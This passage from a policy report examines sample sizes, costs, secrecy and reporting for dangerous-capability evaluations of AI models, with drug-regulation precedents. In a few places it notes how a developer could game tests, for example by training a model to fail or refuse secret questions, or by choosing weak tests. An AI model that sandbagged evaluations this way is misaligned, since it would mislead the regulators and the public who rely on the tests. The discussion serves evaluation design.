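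A commercial market could bring the price down. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosts them for its customers, which spreads the cost of each over several buyers. But many developers could rent the same scenarios and practise on them, so a regulator would have to check that a model had not been trained on them.

Running costs could rise, even if they start low. AISI found that models got further when testers gave them more computation, with no sign of levelling off, so testers who want to see a model's full ability have a reason to keep spending. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen sharply, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Testing a single model on one popular set of programming tasks could cost thousands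 of dollars. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a university group may struggle to pay it for every new model.

### Paying for people in uplift trials

Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. It would have needed 700 participants to detect a doubling, which would have cost $8.7 million at the same rate. The real figure would be lower because most of the costs were fixed, according to METR's author.

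Shorter trials cost far less. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) records about £210,000 for a short laboratory study of whether AI makes synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. In August 2025 the department signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. The contract covers about 20 uplift studies with an average of 200 participants, plus 20 to 40 larger studies of how AI affects people (DSIT, 2025). Recruitment, payment and the platform would cost at most about £1,250 per participant in the uplift studies, even if those studies used the whole £5 million.

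At that price, a trial with 440 people per group would cost at most £1.1 million before design and grading. That is enough people for 95% power to detect a doubling from Active Site's base rate. But each of these studies lasts about four hours, whereas Active Site's participants had 39 sessions of that length. If a regulator specified only the number of participants, developers would find the four-hour version very attractive, even though few dangerous projects can be completed in that time.

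### How quickly items wear out

A set of questions is *saturated* when the best models correctly answer nearly all the questions that can be answered correctly. LAB-Bench appeared in 2024, and a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy that closed the following spring cited it as a test at or near saturation, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. Laurent and colleagues made their 2026 successor harder, and models scored 26 to 46 points lower on it. METR's author observes that models beat most benchmarks within months.

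Cyber ranges have not lasted much longer, as the two models that beat Zero Energy showed.

Items that a model has mastered no longer help to compare it with its successor. If two models solve the same 80% of a 617-item set every time, only the other 123 items can show a difference between them. Writing 494 new items to restore the set to 617 useful ones costs about $0.7 million.

The cost of meeting a minimum sample size is therefore better expressed per year. A 617-item set costs $440,000 a year if it lasts two years. If it lasts six months, it costs about $1.8 million a year, nearly as much as repeating Active Site's trial annually. METR's author argues in defence of trials that a benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but if its main value was to show that models did worse than experts, it loses that value once they do better.

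Replacement items tend to cost more than the ones they replace. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, and it expected to pay $0.2 million to $5 million per project. At $100 an hour, one expert's attempt at a three-day task costs $2,400, excluding the cost of writing and reviewing the task.

Not every saturated test needs replacing, though. A developer that accepts that its model has the capability needs harder items only to argue that the model falls short of a higher threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. The old items are also still useful for weaker models. Code World Model scored roughly as well as human experts on the virology test and no better than other open models, so Meta did not need a harder test.

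### Can AI models write the items?

Questions drafted by AI cost very little when the answer is in a document. The system in *OKBench* (2025) generated and checked 2,350 multiple-choice questions from one day's news for $4.21. In *FinInteract* (2026), which uses company filings, an accepted question cost 31 cents in model fees, although only about 11% of the passages produced one. That price excludes the cost of having people check a sample of the results.

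*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is closer to a dangerous-capability test, because it measures whether coding agents succeed at harmful tasks. Its developers scored 1,046 AI-written candidates and kept 150, at a cost of $8.16 each. Seventy percent of the cost came from running AI agents on the candidates rather than from drafting them.

Even $8.16 is less than 1% of the price of an expert's virology question. But these prices aren't adjusted for similarity between items, and a model that writes ten questions from one example may produce ten near-copies. Suppose a developer buys 30 expert questions at $1,430 each and has a model write nine variants of each question at $8.16 per variant. The table shows the cost per independent item for this 300-item set, first with no human checking and then with an expert spending one hour, at $100, checking each variant.

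| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | Cost per effective item, unchecked | Cost per effective item, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158 | $290 | $460 |
| 0.5 | 55 | $830 | $1,320 |
| 0.8 | 37 | $1,230 | $1,970 |

If the variants differ a lot, they cut the price by two-thirds even after checking. If the correlation between variants of the same question is 0.5, the saving almost disappears, and at 0.8 the developer would do better to pay for new expert questions. Adding more variants doesn't solve the problem, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of original questions divided by the correlation. With 30 original questions and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 60, however many variants the model writes. At that correlation, an effective sample of 299 would need at least 150 original questions.

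Whether the checking is necessary depends on the subject. A news article or company filing contains the answer to a question about it, but often no document records why a virus culture failed, so someone with laboratory experience has to confirm that the model's answer is right. A program can usually confirm whether a cyberattack worked, and software can check some biology tasks too. Laurent and colleagues wrote software that simulates DNA copying to check whether a model's design would work, which let them generate hundreds of tasks from 20 templates.

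AI drafting looks most promising for cyber tasks and for calculations in molecular biology. For practical laboratory knowledge, it may produce questions that are too easy, because if a model can write a question and answer it correctly, other models of its generation can probably answer it too. A regulator could accept AI-written items if the developer reports the effective sample size, measured on several models.

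### Is the cost proportionate?

EU law requires regulators' demands to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, which organised the workshops behind the article, though they write in a personal capacity. The article gives no costs in money, but its method can be applied to the costs above.

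A *suitable* test reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. Among other things, it must be rigorous and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. A test that would usually miss a dangerous improvement fails this condition however little it costs, so proportionality can justify a minimum requirement as well as limit it. Mougan and colleagues want the minimum level of effectiveness decided case by case, and they list the minimum amount of information a test must provide as an open research problem.

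A test is *necessary* if no less burdensome test is equally effective. Rules that fix the number of items are hard to justify under this condition. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes 776 items, worth $1.1 million, if each model gets its own set, but only about 118, worth $170,000, if they share one, as in the design based on Miller's example. Requiring 388 items per model would therefore make the developer spend over $900,000 more for no additional evidence, while specifying the detectable effect instead would let it choose the cheaper design.

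Mougan and colleagues also suggest testing in tiers, starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. Their example uses three sets of cyber tasks. HonestCyberEval shows the model which code contains the flaw, so a model that still fails is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym has many more cases and gives stronger statistical evidence, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

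Tiered testing would spare most developers the largest bills. The 37 items that are usually enough for a model 20 points below the threshold cost $53,000, while the 617 items needed for a borderline model cost $880,000. The cheaper tier must still have enough items to support the developer's conclusion, or developers could use it to avoid the more expensive one.

A test is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could lead to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The $4.3 million set of 2,995 items would pay for itself if it made such an attack 0.043 percentage points less likely. That reduction seems small, but nobody can measure it, and a smaller test might achieve most of it. Mougan and colleagues conclude that this last step needs a value judgment informed by science. They add that the precautionary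 principle, which also binds EU regulators, favours continuing to test until there is adequate confidence in the result.

They would judge the burden relative to a developer's size and capacity. A set costing $880,000 is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 9% for one that earns $10 million. They would also consider how far the developer caused its own difficulties. A company that leaves two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it could not argue that a two-month test is disproportionate.

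However, a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's, so the company's size is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence. It would be better to reduce the cost of producing the same evidence, for example by letting the company use test items that a public body has already paid for.

Expensive tests are a heavier burden for publishers of open weights, many of whom earn little from each copy of a model. But Mougan and colleagues count open release among the early signs of risk that could justify a more demanding test. Meta compared Code World Model with other open models, which is a reasonable way to judge whether a release adds to the danger. With 101 questions and scores near the experts' 21%, though, two models would have to differ by about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less because the models answered the same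 questions. Publishers of open weights also cannot make up for weak evidence by adding safeguards, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

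## Why are the items kept secret, and can a secret test be checked for size?

Developers could meet a minimum sample size more easily if they pooled their expert questions, but many of those questions are secret. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three of its newer tests, on molecular biology, human pathogens and very rare expert knowledge, as non-public. Organisations keep questions secret because an attacker could learn from them, because they lose their value once a model has trained on them, or because they draw on classified knowledge. Secrecy makes large tests harder to build, but outsiders can still check a test's size if its owner publishes a few numbers about it.

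### Three reasons for secrecy

A good question about laboratory work may describe a failed experiment and require the model to explain the failure. If the experiments resemble steps in making a weapon, a few hundred such questions with answers would amount to a troubleshooting manual. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts private test sets in the most restricted of its three tiers. Only developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision should normally see them.

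Similar caution applies even to reading material. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* is a request form for a collection of papers that researchers use to test methods of making models forget dangerous knowledge. Applicants must name all their collaborators and agree not to pass the papers on. Every extra writer or reviewer of test questions could leak them. Owners therefore have a reason to keep the group small, but a small group writes fewer questions, and probably more similar ones.

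The second reason for secrecy is that a model can be trained on questions that are public. It may then remember the answers and score too high, which leads to a false alarm. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train its model to fail or refuse those questions, which would produce a false negative.

SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests and adds canary strings, which are distinctive bits of text that make leaked copies easy to find. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores so that the developer cannot work on particular questions. It also keeps holdout sets that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models score differently on them.

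Holding back questions to check for leaks leaves fewer for the main test, and a small holdout can reveal only large gaps. If the owner of a 250-question test holds back 50, and a model tries each question once and scores near 50%, the gap between its scores on those 50 and the other 200 would have to be at least about 22 points for the owner to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Leaked questions could therefore raise a model's score considerably before anyone noticed.

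If the only worry is that models will be trained on the questions, the owner can publish them after switching to new ones, and outsiders can then check old results. But dangerous questions have to stay secret even after models can answer them reliably.

Classified questions are probably the hardest to produce in large numbers. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified, whoever writes it down, so only people with a security clearance may write or review a question that contains it. A company's own testers may not be allowed to see why their model failed. If the answers are classified too, the test has to run on approved computers, and the developer may learn little more than whether the model passed.

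Pooling questions is difficult in all three cases. If a developer's model answers none of its 100 private questions correctly, the developer can show that the true success rate is below about 3%. Three such developers could lower that limit to about 1% by pooling their questions, if the model still answered none correctly. But each would have to show its questions to two competitors, trust them not to train on the questions and, for classified material, obtain clearances. The Frontier Model Forum sees some value in sharing private sets through trusted networks such as its own.

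### What outsiders can check without the questions

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria range from how testers built and graded a test to how they interpreted the result. A developer may leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement about them.

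The table lists the numbers that matter most for a minimum size. Publishing them reveals none of the questions.

| What a developer can publish | What readers can work out | Does STREAM ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different items, and how many the full set has | The margin of error or upper confidence bound | Yes |
| Trials per item | Whether repeated answers inflate the apparent size | Yes |
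| Groups of similar items, and the correlation within them | The effective sample size | No |
| Confidence interval | Whether the score is clearly below a threshold | Yes, but not what it covers |
| Minimum detectable effect | How large a rise the test could have missed | No |
| Refusals | How many items the model really attempted | Yes |
| Number, qualifications and scores of human experts | How certain the human baseline is | Yes |

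Kaur's reporting template would fill the two gaps. A report can also meet STREAM even if the test is much too small, because McCaslin and colleagues assess only whether readers have enough information to judge the test.

Even a few of these numbers let readers estimate a test's margin of error. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that SecureBio's molecular biology test has 200 questions and that Reflection, Beam's developer, ran each model on it three times. Beam scored 48.5%, eighth among 13 models. From these figures, readers can calculate a margin of roughly 5 to 7 points either way, depending on how much the answers varied between runs. The models just above and below Beam scored 51.8% and 47.7%, both within that margin, so the ranking means little. Beam's lead over the human reference score of 33% is well outside the margin.

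A confidence interval can mislead readers who aren't told what it covers. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 96 questions of rare expert knowledge, at least ten times each, and reported a score of 53.2% ± 0.6%. The 0.6 presumably describes variation between runs. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, the choice of questions alone makes the score uncertain by about 6 points either way. A regulator who took 0.6 as the total uncertainty would think 96 questions were plenty.

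Refusals can also reduce the number of questions behind a score. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Reflection used 100 questions from this test. If Opus 4 was given the same number, its score is based on fewer than ten questions, and those may be the least sensitive ones.

### What companies have disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-documented test in Google's report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in Anthropic's met 11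 of 23.

For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three gave an example question or said which results would have changed its conclusions.

Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in late 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described how they drew out their models' abilities, including the number of attempts in some tests. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at its capture-the-flag challenges, and Google 10 to 50 in its cyber tests. The institute found no such information from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

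Some 2026 reports, such as Beam's, are more detailed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* refers readers to a technical report with every benchmark score and a full description of the methods.

Uplift trials are harder to check because some are never published. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the interviews described earlier, reports that 3 of the 16 studies discussed were unlikely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Published studies often omit important details of their methods for safety reasons. A regulator that relied on published trials would not know how many others had been run or what they had found.

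### What only a reader of the questions can judge

Someone has to read the questions to judge whether they are relevant, correctly marked and different from one another. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues note that readers could not tell whether these tested factual knowledge or reasoning and planning. Readers can use the number of questions to calculate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way for a score of 50%, but they cannot tell from it whether a high score would be alarming.

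A test can also be too easy to show an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Adding more questions in the easier format might not have revealed this difference.

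In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network NAAIMES tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. A cleared reviewer would not have to read every item. If a random sample of 54 items from a set of 300 contains no faulty ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the whole set contains fewer than 15.

Sampling is less effective for finding near-copies, because the reviewer has to draw both questions in a pair. If the set contained 15 duplicated pairs, the sample would include a complete pair less than 40% of the time. But once a dozen models have answered all 300 questions, a program can list the pairs where each model got both questions right or both wrong, and the reviewer can read those. If each model had an even chance on every question, about 11 of the 44,850 possible pairs would match by chance. Very easy and very hard questions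 would add many more chance matches, so the method works best on questions that some models pass and others fail.

SecureBio doesn't give developers results for individual questions, so it would have to run this check itself or let a government institute do it. An institute would be better, since SecureBio wrote the questions. But reviewers could be hard to find. When Paskov and colleagues looked for people with experience of uplift studies, the experts they interviewed kept recommending people already on their list.

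### Does publishing the detectable effect help an attacker?

Publishing a test's minimum detectable effect shows everyone how much the test could miss. An attacker might look for models that have passed only weak tests. A developer might improve its model in steps too small for the test to detect, or choose the least sensitive test that the rules allow.

An attacker would learn little from a detectable effect of 22 points, because that figure describes the test and doesn't indicate whether the model is dangerous or what it is good at. They could learn more by asking the model for help. Anyone can also estimate the detectable effect from the number of questions, which many reports already give. The Frontier Model Forum says public reports should mention limitations such as concerns about statistical power.

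Developers are a more serious worry, but keeping a test's size secret wouldn't help much, because a developer that runs its own tests knows how large they are. Comparing every release with the same reference model would guard against capability rising in steps too small to detect, and a limit on the detectable effect would rule out the least sensitive tests.

Figures for each topic are more sensitive than the overall figure. If only 5 of 300 questions concern one step in making a weapon, publishing that number would show a developer where a model's improvement would probably go unnoticed. The test's owner should publish the overall figure and give the breakdown only to cleared reviewers.

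The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. They argue that outsiders need to check such a claim, and that the details are less dangerous because the evaluator has found no capability to exploit. The second argument assumes the null result is correct. The first is stronger, because outside reviewers might catch a false negative.

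### Proving later what was fixed beforehand

Numbers published after a test don't show whether the developer chose its threshold before seeing the score. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but outsiders have to take its word for that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a register that would use sealed preregistration, in which a developer gives its confidential plan to a body that records the date and keeps a copy.

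A developer can also commit to its plan without showing it to anyone, by publishing a *hash* of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

The developer puts the questions, answers, number of trials and decision rule into a file and publishes the file's hash before testing. Later, the developer shows the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could uncover a very short plan by hashing "40 questions", "41 questions" and so on until a hash matched.

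The developer can hash each question separately, again with a random number, and then publish a hash of the whole list of codes. An auditor can then choose 54 questions at random and check that they belong to the original set without seeing the other 246. Because the auditor chooses after the developer has published the hash, the developer can't write 54 good questions for inspection and fill the rest with copies.

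A hash doesn't prove that the developer ran no earlier tests. The developer could try several tests in private and commit only to one it knew the model would pass. It could also publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the most flattering. A regulator would therefore have to register every commitment, require the developer to reveal all the plans to an auditor and, where possible, ensure that the developer commits before the final model exists. If the developer gives nobody the plan itself, the auditor may discover only after the model's release that the test was too small. If the developer also gave the full plan to a government institute, the institute could object in time.

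## What happened when other regulators fixed sample sizes or effects to be ruled out?

Regulators of drugs, chemicals and manufactured goods have set minimums like these for decades and have since withdrawn or relaxed several. The closest precedent for dangerous-capability tests is a rule on diabetes drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 2008 and withdrew in 2020. The FDA specified how large a harm a company had to rule out, and the company worked out how large a trial it needed.

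### Diabetes drugs and the risk ratio

Before 2008, the FDA approved diabetes drugs mainly on evidence that they lowered blood sugar. In 2007, researchers combined about 40 small trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, and found that it seemed to raise the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The trials companies ran to win approval were too small to show such an effect. For three drugs under review in 2008, the FDA (2018) counted only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. With two groups of equal size, even 40 events could reliably rule out only a 2.8-fold or larger increase in risk.

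The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had considered a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. The 1.8 limit let a drug reach patients with about a fifth of the evidence that a limit of 1.3 would have required.

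*History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance and Overview of the Guidance Recommendations* (Yanoff, 2018), an FDA presentation to the agency's advisers, lists how many events a trial needs to have a 90% chance of excluding each ratio. The figures assume that the drug has no effect on risk and that 3% of patients have an event each year.

| Risk ratio to exclude | Events needed | Patient-years (one patient followed for one year) |
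|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 |

Companies fixed the number of events in advance and ran each trial until they reached it. This solves the problem that undermined Active Site's biology trial, in which researchers expected 45 successes but saw only nine. Under this rule, they would have had to keep recruiting until they reached 45, which would have taken about 765 people instead of 153 at the observed success rate.

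Companies could meet the first limit by pooling their ordinary trials. The maker of dapagliflozin did so with 178 events among 9,339 patients, and its upper limit was 1.09. But *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) found that every new type of diabetes drug approved since 2008 had also gone through a dedicated trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. A large trial could cost the manufacturer upward of $500 million, according to Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018), or about 260 times as much as Active Site's. Bristol-Myers Squibb left the field, and other companies cut their investment because of the cost.

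To collect events faster, companies recruited people who already had heart disease or were at high risk of it. Over 70% of adults with diabetes have no cardiovascular disease, so the trials were less informative about the typical patient. An uplift trial could similarly reach its target sooner by recruiting biology graduates, but it would be less informative about novices.

None of the trials found that a drug increased the risk the FDA was worried about. Two had found a benefit by 2016. Empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and liraglutide reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 13%. The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. Patients on saxagliptin had 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, and those on canagliflozin had about twice as many amputations. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular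 Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) gives both figures.

It is hard to say whether the rule did more good than harm. *Estimating the incremental net health benefit of requirements for cardiovascular risk evaluation* (Chawla, Mytelka and colleagues, 2014) modelled its effects over 35 years and estimated a net loss of 1.80 million life-years. Nearly all of the loss came from drugs that companies would no longer develop, while avoiding dangerous drugs saved only 0.02 million life-years. The model assumed fixed research budgets, and its published breakdown does not list benefits that the trials might discover. The clean trial results do not prove that the rule was unnecessary, because companies may have dropped some risky drugs to avoid expensive trials they expected to fail, and those drugs would not appear in the results.

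In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement to rule out this risk for every new diabetes drug, but the agency withdrew the guidance in March 2020. Its proposed replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), mostly sets minimum numbers of patients and lengths of treatment. A company would need 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years, and minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. The FDA would ask for enough events to rule out a particular risk only if it had a specific concern.

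The proposed counts would provide much weaker evidence about heart attacks. If 1% of patients had an event each year and the control group was the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 80 events across both groups, enough to exclude roughly a doubling of risk. According to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*, companies still called the 4,000 patient-years unnecessarily large and unjustified in their comments. A regulator can defend a limit of 1.3 by explaining why a larger risk would be unacceptable, but it is harder to justify requiring 4,000 patient-years rather than 3,000.

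In May 2026 the FDA still listed the replacement as a draft not for implementation. Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) does not include a revised draft among those planned for the year.

Some companies still run these trials. *Orforglipron Shows CV Safety vs Insulin Glargine in ACHIEVE-4* (Halpern, 2026) reports on one with 2,749 adults. The risk ratio for Eli Lilly's new drug was 0.84, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.20. That would have met the old limit of 1.3 with only about 125 events, because patients on the drug did better than those on insulin. If the drug had made no difference, a trial with so few events would have had about a 30% chance of meeting the limit.

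### Heart rhythm and the 10-millisecond limit

In the 1990s, doctors discovered that several common medicines, including the allergy drug terfenadine, could cause a sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The disturbance is too rare to measure in a normal trial, but drugs that cause it usually lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that lasts about 400 milliseconds and appears on an electrocardiogram. In 2005 the ICH, an international body in which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, based its E14 guideline on this interval.

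Under E14, a company gives volunteers, usually healthy ones, the drug at doses that include some higher than patients would normally take, and compares them with people on a placebo. The upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect on the QT interval must be below 10 milliseconds. Regulators chose this limit because drugs that lengthened the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less did not seem to cause the dangerous rhythm. A study that rules out an effect of 10 milliseconds gives reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5.

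Companies pay for these studies too, but they are much smaller than the diabetes trials because every volunteer provides a measurement. Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 3 milliseconds on average, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. About 18 people, each taking both the drug and the placebo, would give a 90% chance of ruling out an effect of 10 milliseconds at a single time point. Real studies need more people because the limit applies at every time point. AI testers could also use smaller samples if they measured how far a model or participant gets in a task, provided partial progress predicts success well enough.

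E14 also asks for a positive control, which is a drug known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study fails to detect that drug's effect, regulators don't trust a finding of no effect for the new drug. AI testers could likewise catch problems that a larger sample cannot fix by running the same test on a model known to have the capability. If that model also failed, they would know that the test, or the way they ran it, was not sensitive enough.

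A drug that exceeds the limit can still win approval, but the company usually has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. This is sensible because the QT interval is an imperfect predictor of dangerous heart rhythms. Ranolazine, a drug for chest pain, lengthens the interval, but a trial with more than 6,500 patients found no increase in serious rhythm disturbances.

Since 2015 the ICH has allowed companies to use data from early trials, in which volunteers take a range of doses, instead of running a dedicated study. Statisticians model how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood, then estimate the effect at the highest level that patients are likely to reach. The 10-millisecond limit still applies. If the volunteers' blood levels were well above the highest level likely in patients, the company may not need a positive control either.

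Researchers had first tried this method on six drugs with known effects, giving each to only nine volunteers. It detected all five that lengthen the interval and cleared the sixth. Vaccaro and colleagues hope that benchmark scores will one day predict uplift in a similar way, but AI researchers do not yet have a comparable set of models with uplift known from good trials.

### Fixed counts of patients and animals

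The ICH's 1994 E1 guideline sets sample sizes for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It asks for about 1,500 patients in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The ICH chose six months because most side effects appear within the first few months. It chose 100 patients for the full year so that, if none of them suffered a particular serious side effect, there would be reasonable assurance that it would affect no more than 3% of patients in a year.

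For cancer tests in rats and mice, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks for at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. With three doses and a control group, a test needs at least 400 animals. The US National Cancer Institute was already using groups of 50 in the 1970s. The company that wants to sell the chemical normally pays for the test.

The table shows what each count can exclude if no cases appear.

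| Rule | Sample | Highest rate still compatible with no cases, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E1, one year | 100 patients | 3% |
| ICH E1, six months | 300 to 600 patients | 1% to 0.5% |
| ICH E1, all patients | 1,500 patients | 0.2% |
| FDA's 2020 diabetes draft, one year | 1,500 patients | 0.2% |
| FDA's 2020 diabetes draft, two years | 500 patients | 0.6% |
| OECD cancer test, one sex at one dose | 50 animals | 5.8% |

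These figures apply only to harms that would not occur without the drug or chemical. Suppose 15 of 1,500 patients (1%) would have a heart attack in a year anyway. A drug that raised the risk by 43%, as rosiglitazone seemed to, would cause about six more. Chance alone would produce 21 or more cases about 8% of the time, so 1,500 patients are too few to reveal the problem even if the researchers know the normal rate exactly. In E1, the ICH allows for larger samples when there is a particular concern, but its standard numbers have not changed since 1994. In its diabetes draft, the FDA asks for 15 times as many patients treated for a year as the ICH does.

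The animal tests are even less sensitive. If none of the 50 control animals develops a certain tumour, at least five of the 50 treated animals must develop it for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A chemical that gave the tumour to 5% of animals would produce a significant result only about 10% of the time, and one that gave it to 1% almost never would. A chemical that caused cancer in one person in a hundred would be a public health disaster, but to detect a 1% rate with 80% power, a laboratory would need about 670 animals of each sex per group.

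Toxicologists make up for the small groups by using very high doses. The highest dose is usually close to the most that the animals can tolerate, so even a weak carcinogen may produce enough tumours to notice. AISI did something similar when it switched off the safeguards on the models it tested in its cyber ranges. Both methods make harm or success more likely instead of enlarging the sample, but testers must then judge whether the result applies under normal conditions. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats at high doses, and American products containing it carried a warning for more than 20 years. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people.

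Regulators have kept the groups of 50 for two-year rat studies, but they no longer always require the study. Since 2022 the ICH has let drug companies argue from other evidence that it would add nothing useful. A company that makes a good case can skip the study, but it cannot run a smaller one and present the result as equally strong.

### Lots of goods and the risks each side bears

Buyers of manufactured goods often inspect a random sample from each lot and accept the whole lot if the sample has no more than an agreed number of defects. Statisticians at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the theory of this *acceptance sampling* in the 1920s. The buyer and seller first agree on what counts as a good lot and a bad one. They also agree on the chance of rejecting a good lot (the seller's risk, often 5%) and the chance of accepting a bad one (the buyer's risk, often 10%).

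Those four numbers determine the sample. If a good lot has 1% defects and a bad one has 5%, the buyer should inspect 132 items and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. To lower the buyer's risk to 5% as well, the buyer has to inspect 181 items and allow up to four defects. A regulator could use the same plan for an AI model by counting successful attacks instead of defects. The public would then bear the buyer's risk, and the developer the seller's.

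The FDA has used acceptance sampling for medical gloves since 1990, after the AIDS epidemic made leaks more dangerous. From a lot of 1,000 surgeons' gloves, inspectors fill 80 with water and accept the lot if no more than three leak. The FDA calls 1.5% the acceptable level of defects, and a lot at that level passes about 97% of the time. But a lot in which 8% of the gloves leak still passes about one time in ten. The 1.5% figure therefore mainly describes how manufacturers are protected from having acceptable lots rejected, though a surgeon could easily mistake it for a limit on leaking gloves.

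In 2008 the FDA lowered the acceptable level of defects for surgeons' gloves from 2.5% to 1.5%. The US Department of Defense went further in its 1996 standard for its own purchases, favouring plans that accept a lot only if the sample has no defects and urging suppliers to prevent defects during production instead of relying on inspection to find them. Allowing no defects is simple, but small samples can still miss bad lots and large ones can reject many good lots. AI tests that allow no successes have the same problem.

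### How far the comparison holds

An inspector can draw gloves at random from a lot because every glove is in the warehouse. There is no complete list of the questions a bioweapon builder might ask, so testers have to write the items themselves, and the formulas give the uncertainty only for items like those. Some AI tests come closer to random sampling, such as government tests of face recognition, which can draw on large existing collections of photographs. In cybersecurity, testers could perhaps sample from a list of known software flaws, but that list would leave out undiscovered flaws.

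Drugs also stay the same while companies test them. The diabetes trial of semaglutide followed patients for a median of 2.1 years, and the FDA could apply the result to the drug that went on sale. AI models change much faster, and several new ones appeared during Active Site's three-month trial. AI models are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because every copy of a fixed model is identical and testers can run it thousands of times without endangering a patient. But a precise result may soon be out of date, because new versions come out and the software that people connect to the model changes.

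Inspectors also adjust their limits based on earlier lots. Under the international standard for acceptance sampling, they tighten the limits if two out of five consecutive lots fail and return to normal after five in a row pass. This works because the lots come from the same production process, so earlier results are evidence about the next lot. AI developers, however, deliberately make each model more capable than the last. Five clean results in a row would therefore be little reason to test the sixth model less thoroughly, and might even be a reason to expect it to be the first to cross the threshold.

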